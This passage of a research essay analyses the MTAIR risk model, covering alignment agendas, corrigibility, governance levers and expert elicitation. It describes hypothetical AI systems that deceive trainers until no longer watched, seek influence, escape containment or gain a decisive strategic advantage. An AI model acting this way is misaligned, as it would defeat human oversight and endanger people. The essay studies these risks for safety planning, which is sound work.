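The shared version starts lower because both agendas fail together when the tools don't exist, but the grant adds 12.8 points there, compared with 6.4 in the simpler diagram. The simpler diagram therefore makes the situation look safer and the grant look half as useful.

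Analytica could have handled a shared node, so the gap was in the model's structure. The team had already included transparency in one other place, the mesa-optimization module. Nodes there represent the chance that inspection reveals deception in a model, or that training with transparency tools prevents it. These nodes are relevant to the condition missing from IDA. In the comments on the post, a researcher who was writing a longer analysis argued that interpretability was probably the best available resource for inner alignment, but cautioned that the most promising scenarios relied on nearly perfect techniques, which the field had barely begun to develop.

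### What the team needed to know about every agenda

The team's difficulties with these three agendas can be put as four questions, which it would have needed answers to for any agenda it added:

1. What would success look like, and how would it lower the risk? This is the agenda's theory of change.
2. Which part of the alignment problem would it solve, and what would have to solve the rest?
3. What does it assume about the way HLMI will be built?
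4. How long will the research take, and how much would more resources help?

A researcher working on the safety of brain-like AI replied to the team's request and was more concerned with the route to HLMI than with its date, because that agenda is useful mainly if the first HLMI uses learning algorithms like those of the human brain. A model that represented only whether the work would finish before HLMI arrived would have missed the agenda's most important assumption.

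The reply also said it would be acceptable for the research either to find a way to set such a system's motivations reliably or to show that no way exists. The second result would count as a failure under a node for successful alignment research because it wouldn't align any system, but it would be a reason to discourage people from building systems of that kind.

This is an extreme case of a problem the team had with every agenda. The success nodes allow only yes or no, and the team did not know how to represent research that misses its final goal but produces useful insights or helps another agenda. A middle value, "partial success", is easy to add, but someone then has to estimate how each partial success affects the outcome in combination with the others. A node that depends on three agendas needs probabilities for 8 combinations if each agenda has two possible results, and for 27 if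 each has three.

The team also left a longer list of agendas and strategies unmodelled, some of them because little had been written about their paths to impact. Its account has no module for debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, or for recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate the next system's work. Hubinger counts both among the major contenders, alongside iterated amplification. The account also has no module for boxing, which means confining a system so that it can do little harm even if it is misaligned. Any model built this way will tend to favour agendas with clear write-ups, whether or not they are the most useful. Arb Research admitted to a similar bias in its review of technical safety work active in 2025, which mostly captured work that researchers could already turn into papers.

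By 2026, HRAD had lost support for reasons its module would have captured. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) quotes MIRI as saying that it moved away from this kind of theoretical work because it had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Google DeepMind left the wider field of agent foundations out of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) because it was not yet confident that the work would add value. It did include better understanding of why a system acts as it does, as an aid to oversight, which is close to the supporting role that MTAIR had trouble representing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) organises much of the field by task, such as risk assessment and verification, instead of by named agenda.

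Plans to have AI agents do alignment research closely resemble IDA, which uses one system to help align a stronger one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a plan in which human researchers and one generation of agents look for a way to align the next. Its main concern is that the resulting research could look convincing but contain errors that neither the humans nor the agents detect. MTAIR's definition of success required a vetted procedure, but people could approve a procedure that doesn't work. To cover that case, the model would need separate nodes for whether the procedure works and whether developers believe it does.

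## From research success to catastrophe

A successful safety agenda changes the red outcomes mainly by making Misaligned HLMI less likely. The team gave that node three conditions, all of which have to hold:

Misaligned HLMI = HLMI arises AND people cannot correct course as they go AND nobody aligns HLMI ahead of time

The safety agendas don't affect the first condition, which comes from the part of the model that estimates when HLMI will arrive. They act on the other two, and success on either is enough to prevent the failure. According to the team, most people in the AI safety community think HLMI must be aligned ahead of time, while some mainstream AI researchers and some safety researchers argue for correcting course. Which view is right affects which agendas are worth funding, because IDA supports course correction, while HRAD and the synthesised utility function mainly support alignment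 ahead of time.

### Correcting course

The model links IDA to catastrophe through a module called Incorrigibility. If the research succeeds, HLMI tries to do what its overseer wants, so it lets people correct dangerous behaviour as it arises. HLMI might also be corrigible without any special research, which the team called alignment "by default".

People might still catch and fix an incorrigible HLMI. If k is the probability that HLMI is corrigible and r is the probability that people manage to fix an incorrigible one, then, treating a corrigible system as certain to be fixable,

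P(people can fix HLMI) = k + (1 − k) × r

Raising k by 10 points adds 9 points to the total if r is 0.1, but only 2 if r is 0.8. Research on corrigibility therefore helps most when people would otherwise struggle to notice misbehaviour or act in time. In the model, r depends on deception and the speed of progress.

Deception comes from the mesa-optimization module, which *Modeling risks from learned optimization* explains. Suppose developers want a program that finds the exit of any maze, but every door in the training mazes, including the exit, is red. The program may learn to look for red doors instead, in which case it has the wrong goal but isn't hiding anything. A deceptive system knows what its trainers want and complies only until it no longer expects them to change it, like an employee who works hard during a trial period and slacks off once hired. A corrigible system is more like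 an employee who wants to do whatever the company wants, isn't sure what that is, and keeps trying to find out.

According to a counting argument, deception is the more likely result, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to deceive, whereas corrigibility requires training to find a very specific link to the trainers' objective. But a deceptive system has to care about what happens after the current round of training and protect its own goal from modification, which may be difficult. The team did not settle which argument is stronger.

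A fault of this kind counts as an inner alignment failure in the module only if the overseers also fail to stop deployment. Stopping it requires them both to know that the system is unsafe and to coordinate to hold it back. The module represents the effect of research with "reduction factors", which scale down the chance of a bad step. One covers work to keep a system's objective stable in new situations, another covers work to keep it from optimizing for future rounds, and a third covers transparency. The team allowed the transparency factor to fall below 1, which would mean the research made overseers more likely to miss the danger, because a deceptive system might exploit weaknesses in the tools.

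Faster progress also lowers r, because people have less time to catch a fault and the system gains more capability before they do. The takeoff modules allow either an intelligence explosion or a switch to a new steady rate of exponential growth. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a class of growth between these, faster than exponential but never vertical, and finds that vertical growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. If so, the cases that leave almost no time for correction probably deserve less weight.

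The team included a second way to correct course, in which AI systems close to HLMI advance safety research faster than they advance capabilities. The plans for automated alignment research discussed earlier would be an example. The team thought this more likely if early HLMI imitates or emulates humans, or if AI can work on the remaining safety problems. In the model, whether AI can work on those problems depends on foundational research and the synthesised utility function, so HRAD can also affect course correction.

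### Aligning HLMI ahead of time

The other route is for agendas that try to get HLMI right on the first attempt. The team mainly had in mind ambitious value learning, which means teaching a system human values well enough that nobody has to keep correcting it. These agendas don't depend on catching misbehaviour after HLMI arrives, so a fast takeoff hurts their chances less. But the work has to be done before HLMI appears or before some earlier point of no return.

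The team kept the module's list of agendas short for simplicity and said others should fit too. IDA doesn't contribute to this route in the model, so someone who expects it to work at the first attempt would have to add an arrow.

### Catastrophe through a decisive strategic advantage

Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI requires the leading project both to achieve a DSA and to be misaligned. A project can be a company team, a state laboratory, a military or a rogue actor, and it includes both the HLMI and the people able to direct it. A project can therefore be misaligned because its HLMI is misaligned, or because its people would use a technically sound HLMI in a way that causes an existential catastrophe. The MTAIR team called the second case existential misuse.

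To achieve a DSA, a project must be able to get one and choose to pursue it. In the model, a project can gain this ability in three ways, provided that governments and other governing systems don't prevent it. Several HLMIs could form a coalition, the first HLMI could pull ahead before it has competitors, or one of many HLMIs could overtake the rest.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* connects these possibilities to takeoff speed. In a fast takeoff, the leaders' research speeds up more than human society does, so laggards have less chance to copy them and capabilities are more likely to be concentrated among a few actors. Martin and Eth also suggest that an incorrigible HLMI might eliminate rival projects by means that a corrigible one would avoid. If so, research on corrigibility would lower the chance of a DSA as well as of misalignment.

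The team found it hard to say how large an advantage is enough. As an upper limit, it used the advantage a project would need to outgrow everyone else and produce more than half of world output. Suppose a project starts with 1% of world output and doubles every three months, while the rest of the world stands still. It needs about 6.6 doublings, or roughly 20 months, to match the other 99%. With a two-year lead over its rivals, it gets there before they have HLMI, but with a one-year lead it doesn't. A project that used manipulation might need a far smaller advantage. The team pointed out that Hitler took over Germany mostly by working the political system, and that Napoleon built his Grande Armée when he was already conquering Europe.

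A project can pursue a DSA because its HLMI seeks influence or because people direct an obedient HLMI to do so. The team called a system influence-seeking if it tends to increase its ability to manipulate people because this is useful for its other goals. The main argument for expecting this is instrumental convergence, the idea that capable agents with very different goals will find resources, self-preservation and influence useful. The team asked separately how strong this idea is in general and how well HLMI meets its conditions. Deceptive alignment is another input to this part of the model, although a system that deceived its trainers to be deployed may not keep seeking influence afterwards.

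### Loss of Control

If no project or coalition gains a DSA, the model has three other ways to reach a point of no return.

| Outcome | Needs Misaligned HLMI | Likely needs a society dependent on AI | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-rolling catastrophe | Yes | Yes | The measures that AI systems pursue diverge badly from what people want |
| Correlated automation failure | Yes | Yes | The systems seek influence |
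| Extreme competition | No | No | Competition destroys most of what people value |

The first two come from Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In the slow-rolling case, AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. For example, a law enforcement system meant to prevent crime learns to lower the number of reported crimes, eventually by suppressing complaints. People keep improving the measures until the whole arrangement is too complex for them to understand. Countries that slow down fall behind, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

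In a correlated automation failure, influence-seeking systems behave well for as long as that brings them influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few of them to fail, the failures make the shock worse, and other systems move outside the conditions they were trained for and fail too. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures early, they may never get a medium-sized one that would prompt a serious response. A user who raised the probability of course correction because of a good record with small failures could therefore be making a mistake.

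The team called the third outcome Extreme Moloch, after the essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Competing aims or human irrationality could cause it. It doesn't require dependence on AI, because people could keep using AI to compete even if they were able to shut it off.

### Putting numbers through the diagram

An invented example shows how much of a research success reaches the end of the diagram. Suppose HLMI arises with probability 0.9, course correction works with probability 0.4 and alignment ahead of time works with probability 0.2, all independently. Then

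P(Misaligned HLMI) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.432

Now suppose research raises the chance of alignment ahead of time to 0.3:

P(Misaligned HLMI) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.378

For the leading project to be misaligned, either its HLMI is misaligned or the people running a technically sound one are dangerous. If the probability of dangerous people is 0.1, the figures before and after the research are

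0.432 + (0.9 − 0.432) × 0.1 = 0.479

0.378 + (0.9 − 0.378) × 0.1 = 0.430

Finally, suppose that once HLMI exists, the leading project gains a DSA with probability 0.3, whatever its goals.

| Outcome | Before the research | After the research | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned HLMI | 43.2% | 37.8% | 5.4 points |
| Misaligned leading project | 47.9% | 43.0% | 4.9 points |
| Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI | 14.4% | 12.9% | 1.5 points |

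The 10-point improvement in alignment lowers the probability of catastrophe by this route by 1.5 points. The rest of the improvement does not reduce this risk because it occurs in scenarios where HLMI never arrives, people would have corrected course anyway, the people in charge are dangerous, or nobody gains a DSA.

Some of that last group still counts toward the reduction in risk, because misaligned HLMI can also lead to Loss of Control. If the probability of this is 0.2 when nobody has a DSA, the research lowers the risk by roughly another 0.8 percentage points (0.054 × 0.7 × 0.2). The probability of extreme competition doesn't change, since it doesn't depend on technical alignment.

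### How the two routes interact

Either route is enough on its own, so each partly substitutes for the other. If course correction worked with probability 0.8 instead of 0.4, the same research would lower the probability of Misaligned HLMI by 1.8 points instead of 5.4. With the original numbers, a funder who could add 10 points to either route's probability of success should choose course correction, which would lower the probability of Misaligned HLMI by 7.2 points. Improving both routes by 10 points would lower it by 11.7 points, slightly less than the sum of the separate gains.

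The substitution follows from the team's logic, and other modellers have drawn the relationship differently. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a takeover by transformative AI leads to doom if the AI is misaligned from the start, or if it is aligned at first but not corrigible, since its aims could drift later. Given a takeover, the probability of doom is

p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄

where p₃ is the probability that the AI starts out misaligned and p₄ is the probability that an initially aligned AI is not corrigible. Safety requires both properties here, so each makes the other more valuable. If the AI is corrigible with probability 0.4, raising initial alignment from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the probability of doom by 4 points. If it is corrigible with probability 0.8, the same improvement lowers it by 8. In MTAIR, better course correction makes alignment ahead of time less valuable. A funder deciding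 whether to concentrate on one kind of research or spread money over both would need to settle this disagreement first, and better probability estimates would not settle it.

Assuming independence can also understate the risk, because takeoff speed affects both course correction and the chance of a DSA, so course correction tends to fail when a DSA is more likely. Suppose a fast and a slow takeoff are equally likely. In the fast one, course correction works with probability 0.1 and the leading project gains a DSA with probability 0.5. In the slow one, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.3, but the probability of Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI rises from 14.4% to 18.3%, nearly all of it from the fast takeoff.

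The comparison between the two routes also changes. If everything is independent, raising the probability of course correction by 10 points would lower the probability of this outcome by 1.9 points, while the same increase for alignment ahead of time would lower it by 1.5. Once speed links the chance of correcting course to the chance of a DSA, either improvement would lower it by 1.9 points, assuming that course correction improves equally at either speed. Alignment ahead of time has a larger effect than before because it helps most when people have little chance to correct course, which is also when a DSA is likely.

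### When better alignment helps the wrong people

In the worked example, misuse cancels a tenth of the gain from research because dangerous people control one in ten technically sound projects. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) explains why reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse. Someone who wants to use artificial general intelligence to set up a dictatorship needs a system that reliably carries out the plan, so this kind of misuse requires sufficient alignment. The paper describes this as a tradeoff that varies with circumstances and needs empirical study, not as an inescapable dilemma.

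The diagram can represent that tradeoff, but the example hides it by fixing the chance of a DSA at 0.3. Suppose instead that the leading project can gain a DSA with probability 0.4. If a misaligned HLMI tries to gain one with probability 0.3, it causes catastrophe this way with probability 0.12. Suppose also that half of the people who might run an obedient HLMI are dangerous, and that those people try with probability 0.9. An obedient HLMI then leads to catastrophe with probability 0.18 (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4), so better alignment research makes this outcome more likely. One half is a pessimistic figure, but the example shows that alignment research and measures to keep HLMI away from dangerous people can't be valued separately.

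The result also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The team required the project holding a DSA to be misaligned. Barrett and Baum similarly assumed that an AI holding a DSA is not in itself a catastrophe, though they noted that people could contest this. A user who thinks world domination by any single project would be catastrophic would set the probability of misuse to 1. Alignment research then does not reduce the risk of catastrophe by this route unless it also makes a DSA less likely.

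### What yes-or-no nodes leave out

The team said that its model's logic was too binary, separating outcomes too sharply and making effects follow too absolutely from causes. For example, the model puts a system whose measure of success has broken down completely under a different outcome from one that was never pursuing the measure, but Christiano sees no clean line between them in his essay.

Misalignment comes in degrees. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that it would not be surprising if AI agents were somewhat misaligned under a weak definition, but that arguing they would permanently disempower humanity requires a much stronger one. MTAIR has the same difficulty, because misaligned HLMI means a failure to make HLMI do what its makers intend, whereas the red outcome requires a project whose goals would lead to an existential catastrophe. Someone who uses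 the weak sense to estimate the probability of misaligned HLMI will enter a high number, and the binary logic will carry all of that probability forward. If only half of the misaligned systems in the worked example were that dangerous, the research would be worth less than half as much by this route, because some of the systems it fixed would have been harmless anyway and would now be available for misuse.

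The team also left out worlds with both aligned and misaligned HLMIs. A method that half of all developers adopt has to count as either a success or a failure, even though aligned systems might help contain the misaligned ones. The team ignored recovery from a temporary loss of control as well. This probably makes the model too pessimistic, and users cannot estimate the value of preparing for recovery, such as by keeping essential services able to run without AI.

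## Governance choices: what was included and what was missing

A government could require essential services to keep working without AI, or limit how much computing power a company may use to train it. In its introduction, the MTAIR team assigned green nodes to "technical or governance agendas", which would include such choices. But the green modules the team later described all cover technical research, and the abstract of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* doesn't mention governance.

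The diagram includes conditions that governments and laboratories can influence, but the team treated them as uncertain facts about the world. The team did not say who could change each condition, so the middle column of this table is an interpretation.

| Condition in the model | Who could change it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Race to HLMI | Governments, laboratories | Budgets, progress in algorithms, secrecy, the fate of weaker projects |
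| Large government project | A government | Budgets, concentration of research |
| Price of computation and project budgets | Governments, funders, laboratories | When HLMI arrives |
| Legal and social barriers to brain emulation | Governments | One of seven routes to HLMI |
| Secrecy about innovations | Laboratories | How widely projects share HLMI capabilities |
| Coordination to hold back an unsafe system | Governments, laboratories | Inner alignment failure |
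| Dangerous people on the leading project | Governments, laboratories | Misuse |
| Governing systems | Governments, international bodies | Whether any project can gain a DSA |
| Incentive to take humans out of the loop | Governments, companies | Society's dependence on AI |

### Racing and computing power

Race to HLMI affects more of the model than most of these conditions do. Besides raising budgets, a race between companies increases investment in better algorithms, so HLMI tends to arrive sooner. If major governments race, a large government project becomes more likely. The team gave such a project a budget of about 1% of the richest country's output, in line with the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project.

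Racing can also concentrate HLMI in fewer hands. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Martin and Eth suggest that it encourages competitors to keep their innovations secret and makes leading projects more likely to eliminate or absorb weaker ones.

A policy that ended the race would therefore give safety researchers more time and spread HLMI across more projects. That spread makes a DSA less likely, but every form of Loss of Control can occur only if nobody has a DSA. The policy could therefore raise the Loss of Control output even as it lowers the other red output.

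Governments could also slow HLMI by limiting the computing power that a project can buy. The length of the delay depends on whether hardware progress is the main driver of progress in algorithms, which the team treated as a crux. For example, a rule might halve every project's budget at a time when the price of computation halves every two years and better algorithms halve the amount HLMI needs over the same period. If algorithms improve regardless of hardware, the two trends together offset the cut in one year. If algorithms improve only when projects reach new levels of computing power, they stall until cheaper chips alone have offset the cut, which takes two years.

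The same crux affects one of the team's forecasts from historical analogy, which gives the chance of HLMI in a particular year as

P = 1 / (Y + m)

Here Y is the number of years that people have been trying, and m reflects how long comparable projects take. Counting from 1956 and using the team's illustrative m of 44, the chance of HLMI arriving in 2022 was 1/(66 + 44), or about 0.9%. The formula leaves out what current systems can do, so this figure is not very useful in 2026. If hardware drives progress, the model uses doublings of computing power instead of years. A freeze on computing power would not change the forecast based on years, but in the forecast based on hardware, the chance of HLMI arriving would be zero until the freeze ended.

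The team thought budget cuts were plausible, perhaps in another "AI winter" (a period when interest and funding collapse), but did not model them because it expected budgets to recover before HLMI. That reasoning doesn't apply to a lasting legal cap.

Among the routes to HLMI, only whole brain emulation, which means running a model of a person's brain on a computer, has a node for overcoming legal and social barriers. The team added it because many people find emulation disturbing or ethically fraught. Deep learning, the route that leading laboratories are following in 2026, has no such node. A ban on emulation would delay HLMI only if emulation would otherwise have been the first route to reach it.

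### Governing systems and human control

Governing systems can block all three ways a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), so a modest improvement in them can have a large effect. The team counted state governments, institutions, laws and norms as governing systems, along with other AI systems, including rival high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) projects.

In the earlier worked example, the leading project gains a DSA with probability 0.3. If stronger institutions reduce this to 0.2, the two red outcomes change as follows:

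| Outcome | DSA probability 0.3 | DSA probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI | 14.4% | 9.6% |
| Loss of Control through misaligned HLMI | 6.0% | 6.9% |

The combined risk falls by 3.9 points, compared with just over 2 points from the alignment research in the same example. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a funder would want both kinds of lever in one model.

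The incentive to take humans out of the loop matters for Loss of Control because a stronger incentive makes society more likely to depend on AI, which makes failing systems harder to switch off. Faster economic growth after HLMI has the same effect. The team thought that regulation and slow political processes might significantly lengthen the economy's doubling time, or even cause periods of stagnation, and acknowledged in its notes on *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* that this part of the model needed much more detail.

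No policy feeds into any of these conditions, and the team described no treaty, licensing rule, tax or liability law. The IDA module includes Investment effect, which links money to the date when research is ready, but the governance conditions have no equivalent.

A user could still lower the probability of a race and see how much the risk falls. That would show the benefit of less racing, but not of a particular treaty, which governments might not sign or might violate. A treaty with inspections could also reduce secrecy directly, and changing only Race to HLMI would leave out that effect. Anyone comparing a treaty with a research grant would have to estimate the chances of signing and compliance, and the effect on secrecy, outside the model.

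### The option of not building HLMI

The team listed never developing HLMI as a third way to avoid Misaligned HLMI, besides correcting course and aligning HLMI ahead of time. They wrote that humanity might coordinate never to build HLMI, but that this was "not currently captured by our model". The diagram has a node for whether HLMI arises, but the inputs that could prevent it are mostly technical, such as hardware that stops improving or methods that fail to scale.

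This is the most serious gap on the governance side, because not building HLMI is the only one of the three that makes every red outcome less likely. Better alignment does nothing about extreme competition and can make misuse easier. In the worked example, HLMI arises with probability 0.9. If coordination lowered this to 0.8 and nothing else changed, the probability of every red outcome would fall by a ninth.

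A modeller might reasonably doubt that every capable country and company would hold back forever, and put the chance of success close to zero. But even a temporary agreement could matter a great deal, because safety research has to finish before HLMI arrives. The slower of the two imaginary agendas discussed earlier shows how much:

| | HLMI in year 5 | HLMI delayed to year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra resources | 5% chance of being ready | 10% |
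| With extra resources | 5% | 45% |

Extra money and a delay together raise the chance by 40 points here, whereas a delay alone achieves little and extra money alone achieves nothing. A funder who expects HLMI in year 5 and relies on a model without a node for delay would therefore see no reason to fund this agenda, even if governments were about to agree on a long pause.

Adding this option would make the lack of an objective node more serious. For a user who scores only whether a catastrophe happens, never building HLMI would almost always score best, because that score leaves out any benefits from HLMI. Users would have to decide how much those benefits are worth to them, so two people who agreed on every probability in the diagram could still disagree about whether to build HLMI.

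### How ASI-PATH represented interventions

Barrett and Baum had already drawn governance choices as decision nodes in 2016. Their model, ASI-PATH, covers artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In its scenarios, humans build a "seed AI" that improves itself until it becomes an ASI. The model attaches an influence diagram to a fault tree, a type of diagram that safety analysts use for nuclear power plants, among other things. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back through the events that could combine to cause it. In ASI-PATH, catastrophe requires all of these conditions:

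- Self-improvement can produce superintelligence.
- Somebody creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so the ASI gains a DSA.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely.

The model has five decision nodes, which influence events lower in the tree.

| Intervention | What it involves | Events it influences |
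|---|---|---|
| Review boards | Assessing projects and stopping, defunding or redirecting risky ones | Creation of each type of seed AI; creation of an ASI without containment |
| Encourage safety | Funding safety research and promoting responsible norms | Failures to make the AI's goals safe, before or during takeoff |
| Enhance humans | Helping people keep up with AI, for example through brain-computer interfaces | Three kinds of slow takeoff |
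| AI confinement | Building restrictions into the AI's hardware or software | The ASI's escape from containment |
| AI enforcement | Using AI systems to stop others from gaining a DSA | The ASI's escape from containment |

Review boards can stop people from building a dangerous system at all, and no node in MTAIR represents a way to do that. Barrett and Baum drew a separate arrow from the boards to each type of seed AI because they thought boards might have more influence over a large dedicated project than over AI that emerges from existing networks such as the internet.

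These differences matter because any one type is enough. If three types each have an independent 30% chance of appearing, the chance of at least one is 66%. A board that halves the chance for one type lowers that figure only to 58%, while a board that halves all three lowers it to 39%.

Encouraging safety research has 30 separate arrows in the model. The model includes three approaches to safe goals: mathematical proof before launch, training during takeoff, and any other approach. Each can fail in five ways, such as a flaw in the theory, a coding error or interference by an adversary, and each failure can happen before or during takeoff, which makes 30 combinations.

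Barrett and Baum also explained how their interventions could fall short. A national board might have no authority over projects abroad and might overlook secret ones. Enhanced humans might create an unsafe ASI themselves. AI enforcement might work only if developers design the first powerful AI as the enforcer, because that AI could keep its advantage over later ones.

ASI-PATH gives no probabilities, costs or effect sizes. Its variables are only true or false, because Barrett and Baum thought that rigorous estimates would take much more research. They labeled two gates "AND/OR?" because it was unclear whether one safety measure would be enough or several would be needed. They suggested giving each possibility a probability, so that the model could include uncertainty about its own structure.

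ASI-PATH therefore cannot be used to rank its five interventions. It also covers fewer kinds of catastrophe than MTAIR, because all its scenarios involve an ASI with a DSA. Its decision nodes represent choices by different actors. A government might set up a review board, while confining an AI would usually be up to the laboratory that built it. Even so, ASI-PATH shows where each intervention is supposed to act, and MTAIR has nothing comparable for governance.

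### Three measures from autumn 2026

Three recent measures can be used to test what MTAIR's diagram can represent. All three came years after the team's posts, so the team did not analyse them.

#### Licences for remote use of AI chips

On 19 November 2026, a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended export controls on advanced AI chips to their remote use. According to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some US-owned buyers. BIS (2026) says it wants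 to stop remote computing in third countries from undermining existing restrictions.

The obvious node for modeling the rule is the computing power available to a potential HLMI project, which MTAIR represents with one figure per year and does not divide by country. If an American company is ahead, the rule leaves that figure, and therefore the HLMI date, roughly unchanged.

The rule would have a clearer effect on lead time, which helps determine whether the leading project can outgrow the rest of the world. The project in the earlier example needed about 20 months to do this, so it would succeed if the rule lengthened an American project's lead from 15 months to 24. In the diagram, the rule could therefore make a DSA more likely, and the risk would depend on whether that project was misaligned.

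Supporters could reply that a longer lead lets the leader slow down and take more care, but the team described no arrow from lead time to safety work. The rule might reduce Race to HLMI by discouraging Chinese projects, or increase it by persuading the Chinese government to fund a larger one.

#### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). No node in MTAIR represents a pause. The model estimates in years when HLMI will arrive by each technical route, so an 11-day stop at one company would not show up in its estimates. The module for correcting course also fits poorly, because it covers what people do once HLMI exists.

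A user could include the pause in the diagram only as evidence. They might take it as a sign that laboratories will hold back systems they think are unsafe, and so raise the probability that overseers would stop a deployment. MTAIR's arrows allow this, but the result would reflect what the pause suggests about OpenAI's future behaviour, not how much risk the pause itself removed.

OpenAI has since begun running frontier training without live internet access. This fits better in ASI-PATH, where it counts as confinement in Barrett and Baum's sense.

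#### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026).

MTAIR has no node for an agreement of this kind. The closest node covers whether intelligence has an upper limit not far above the human level. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, such a limit rules out an intelligence explosion through better software. An agreed limit could do the same as long as everyone kept to it, but people can break agreements, so the model would need a separate node for the probability of compliance. An agreed limit might also leave open a second route to an intelligence explosion, in which HLMIs design better hardware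 that runs more HLMIs, and these design still better hardware. This can continue even if no single system becomes more capable.

The choice of measure also matters. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In an example from the MTAIR team's notes, a larger language model might improve from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on a prediction test, which looks like steady progress. But the larger model might be able to plan a year ahead instead of a day, and so run a company instead of just writing news articles. MTAIR would not capture this difference because it treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as roughly one quantity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic similarly argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable and is easy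 to game.

The proposal would also reverse the model's relationship between safety research and HLMI. In MTAIR, safety research may or may not finish before HLMI arrives. If laboratories had to show adequate safeguards first, HLMI might have to wait for the research, so the diagram would need an arrow from the research date to the HLMI date. But the Extra time node already lets safety research speed up when there are signs that HLMI is close. If those signs depend on the HLMI date, the two connections form a loop, which an acyclic model cannot contain. A modeller could avoid the loop by giving each year its own nodes, so that this year's research affects next year's capabilities, but the diagram would become much larger.

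## Adding probabilities: expert elicitation and the 2023 model

A funder comparing a treaty with a research grant needs probabilities, and most of those in the MTAIR diagram can't be estimated from past events. The team planned to get them through elicitation, the structured questioning of experts. But they thought AI safety wasn't ready for the approach available in fields where people agree on what the uncertainties are. In those fields, modellers can show experts a diagram, ask whether its arrows are right, collect a probability distribution for each node, average the answers and run the simulation.

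### Concepts before numbers

Experts can interpret the same question differently. Their forecasts of when HLMI will arrive are of little use if they have different machines in mind or doubt that the concept makes sense. Questions about mesa-optimization are even harder because researchers disagree about what counts as a mesa-optimizer. People who have never worried about the problem may also be unable to answer, so the replies would come mainly from those who already take it seriously.

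The team therefore started with pile sorting, a method from sociology and anthropology. A participant gets cards, each labeled with an AI safety term, and groups them in whatever way helps explain what the terms mean. Participants talk while they sort, and they can add cards for missing terms or copy a card that belongs in several piles. The researcher asks why certain cards went together, how the piles relate and whether others in the field would agree. The team wanted to compare the final arrangement and notes from each session across experts.

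If one participant groups "corrigibility" with "boxing" and other ways of restraining a system, while another groups it with "value learning", they probably mean different things by a corrigible HLMI. Averaging their probabilities for it would then mix answers to two different questions.

David Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble were developing these methods. When the team described the plan, the three had tested the methods internally but had not used them with outside experts, and they had found no way to summarise a session except through long qualitative discussion. In the meantime, the team relied on feedback from the community, which *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* describes as a form of elicitation in itself.

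The team planned to add probabilities later, possibly using other people's estimates. It expected to ask people in AI safety and nearby fields about disputes over definitions, but machine learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists might know more about other nodes. Someone who is good at finding useful ways to think about a problem may be bad at assigning probabilities, so the team considered combining experts with generalist forecasters.

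The team did not expect to settle the disputes between experts. If one expert gives a claim a 15% probability and another gives it 80%, an average of 47.5% hides the disagreement, so the team planned to give the node a distribution over probability estimates. Some answers could also change the diagram. For example, if an expert says that hardware growth depends on whether early AI speeds up the economy, the team could add an arrow to show that dependence.

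Other doubts apply to the whole model rather than to a particular node, such as whether anyone can forecast AI decades ahead, whether the elicitation worked, and whether the diagram has the right structure. The team called these meta-uncertainties and wanted to include them explicitly. A user who distrusts long-range forecasts could then put less confidence in all of the model's results.

The team built part of the software before it had the numbers to put into it. In *All of Aryeh Englander's Comments + Replies*, Englander told a reader that the team's copy of the graph could expand and collapse, and that it recalculated its results from numbers a user typed in. The team had built a dashboard for this but left it out of the 2021 posts because it belonged to the project's second phase. Englander, a mathematician and AI researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory,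 later wrote MTAIR's published quantitative model with two co-authors.

### Six inputs from a different argument

That model, which Martin and colleagues released on 25 August 2023, does not put numbers on the 2021 map. It uses an argument by Joe Carlsmith, then a senior research analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, about "APS" systems. These have advanced capabilities, can plan, and are strategically aware, meaning roughly that they understand their own position in the world. The user answers six questions with a probability each:

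1. Will it be feasible to build APS systems by a chosen date, such as 2070?
2. Will there be strong incentives to build them?
3. Will it be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in misaligned ways than to build superficially useful ones that do?
4. Will misaligned systems, once deployed, cause damage on a very large scale?
5. Will the human response fail to prevent a complete takeover?
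6. Will the takeover destroy or severely curtail humanity's potential?

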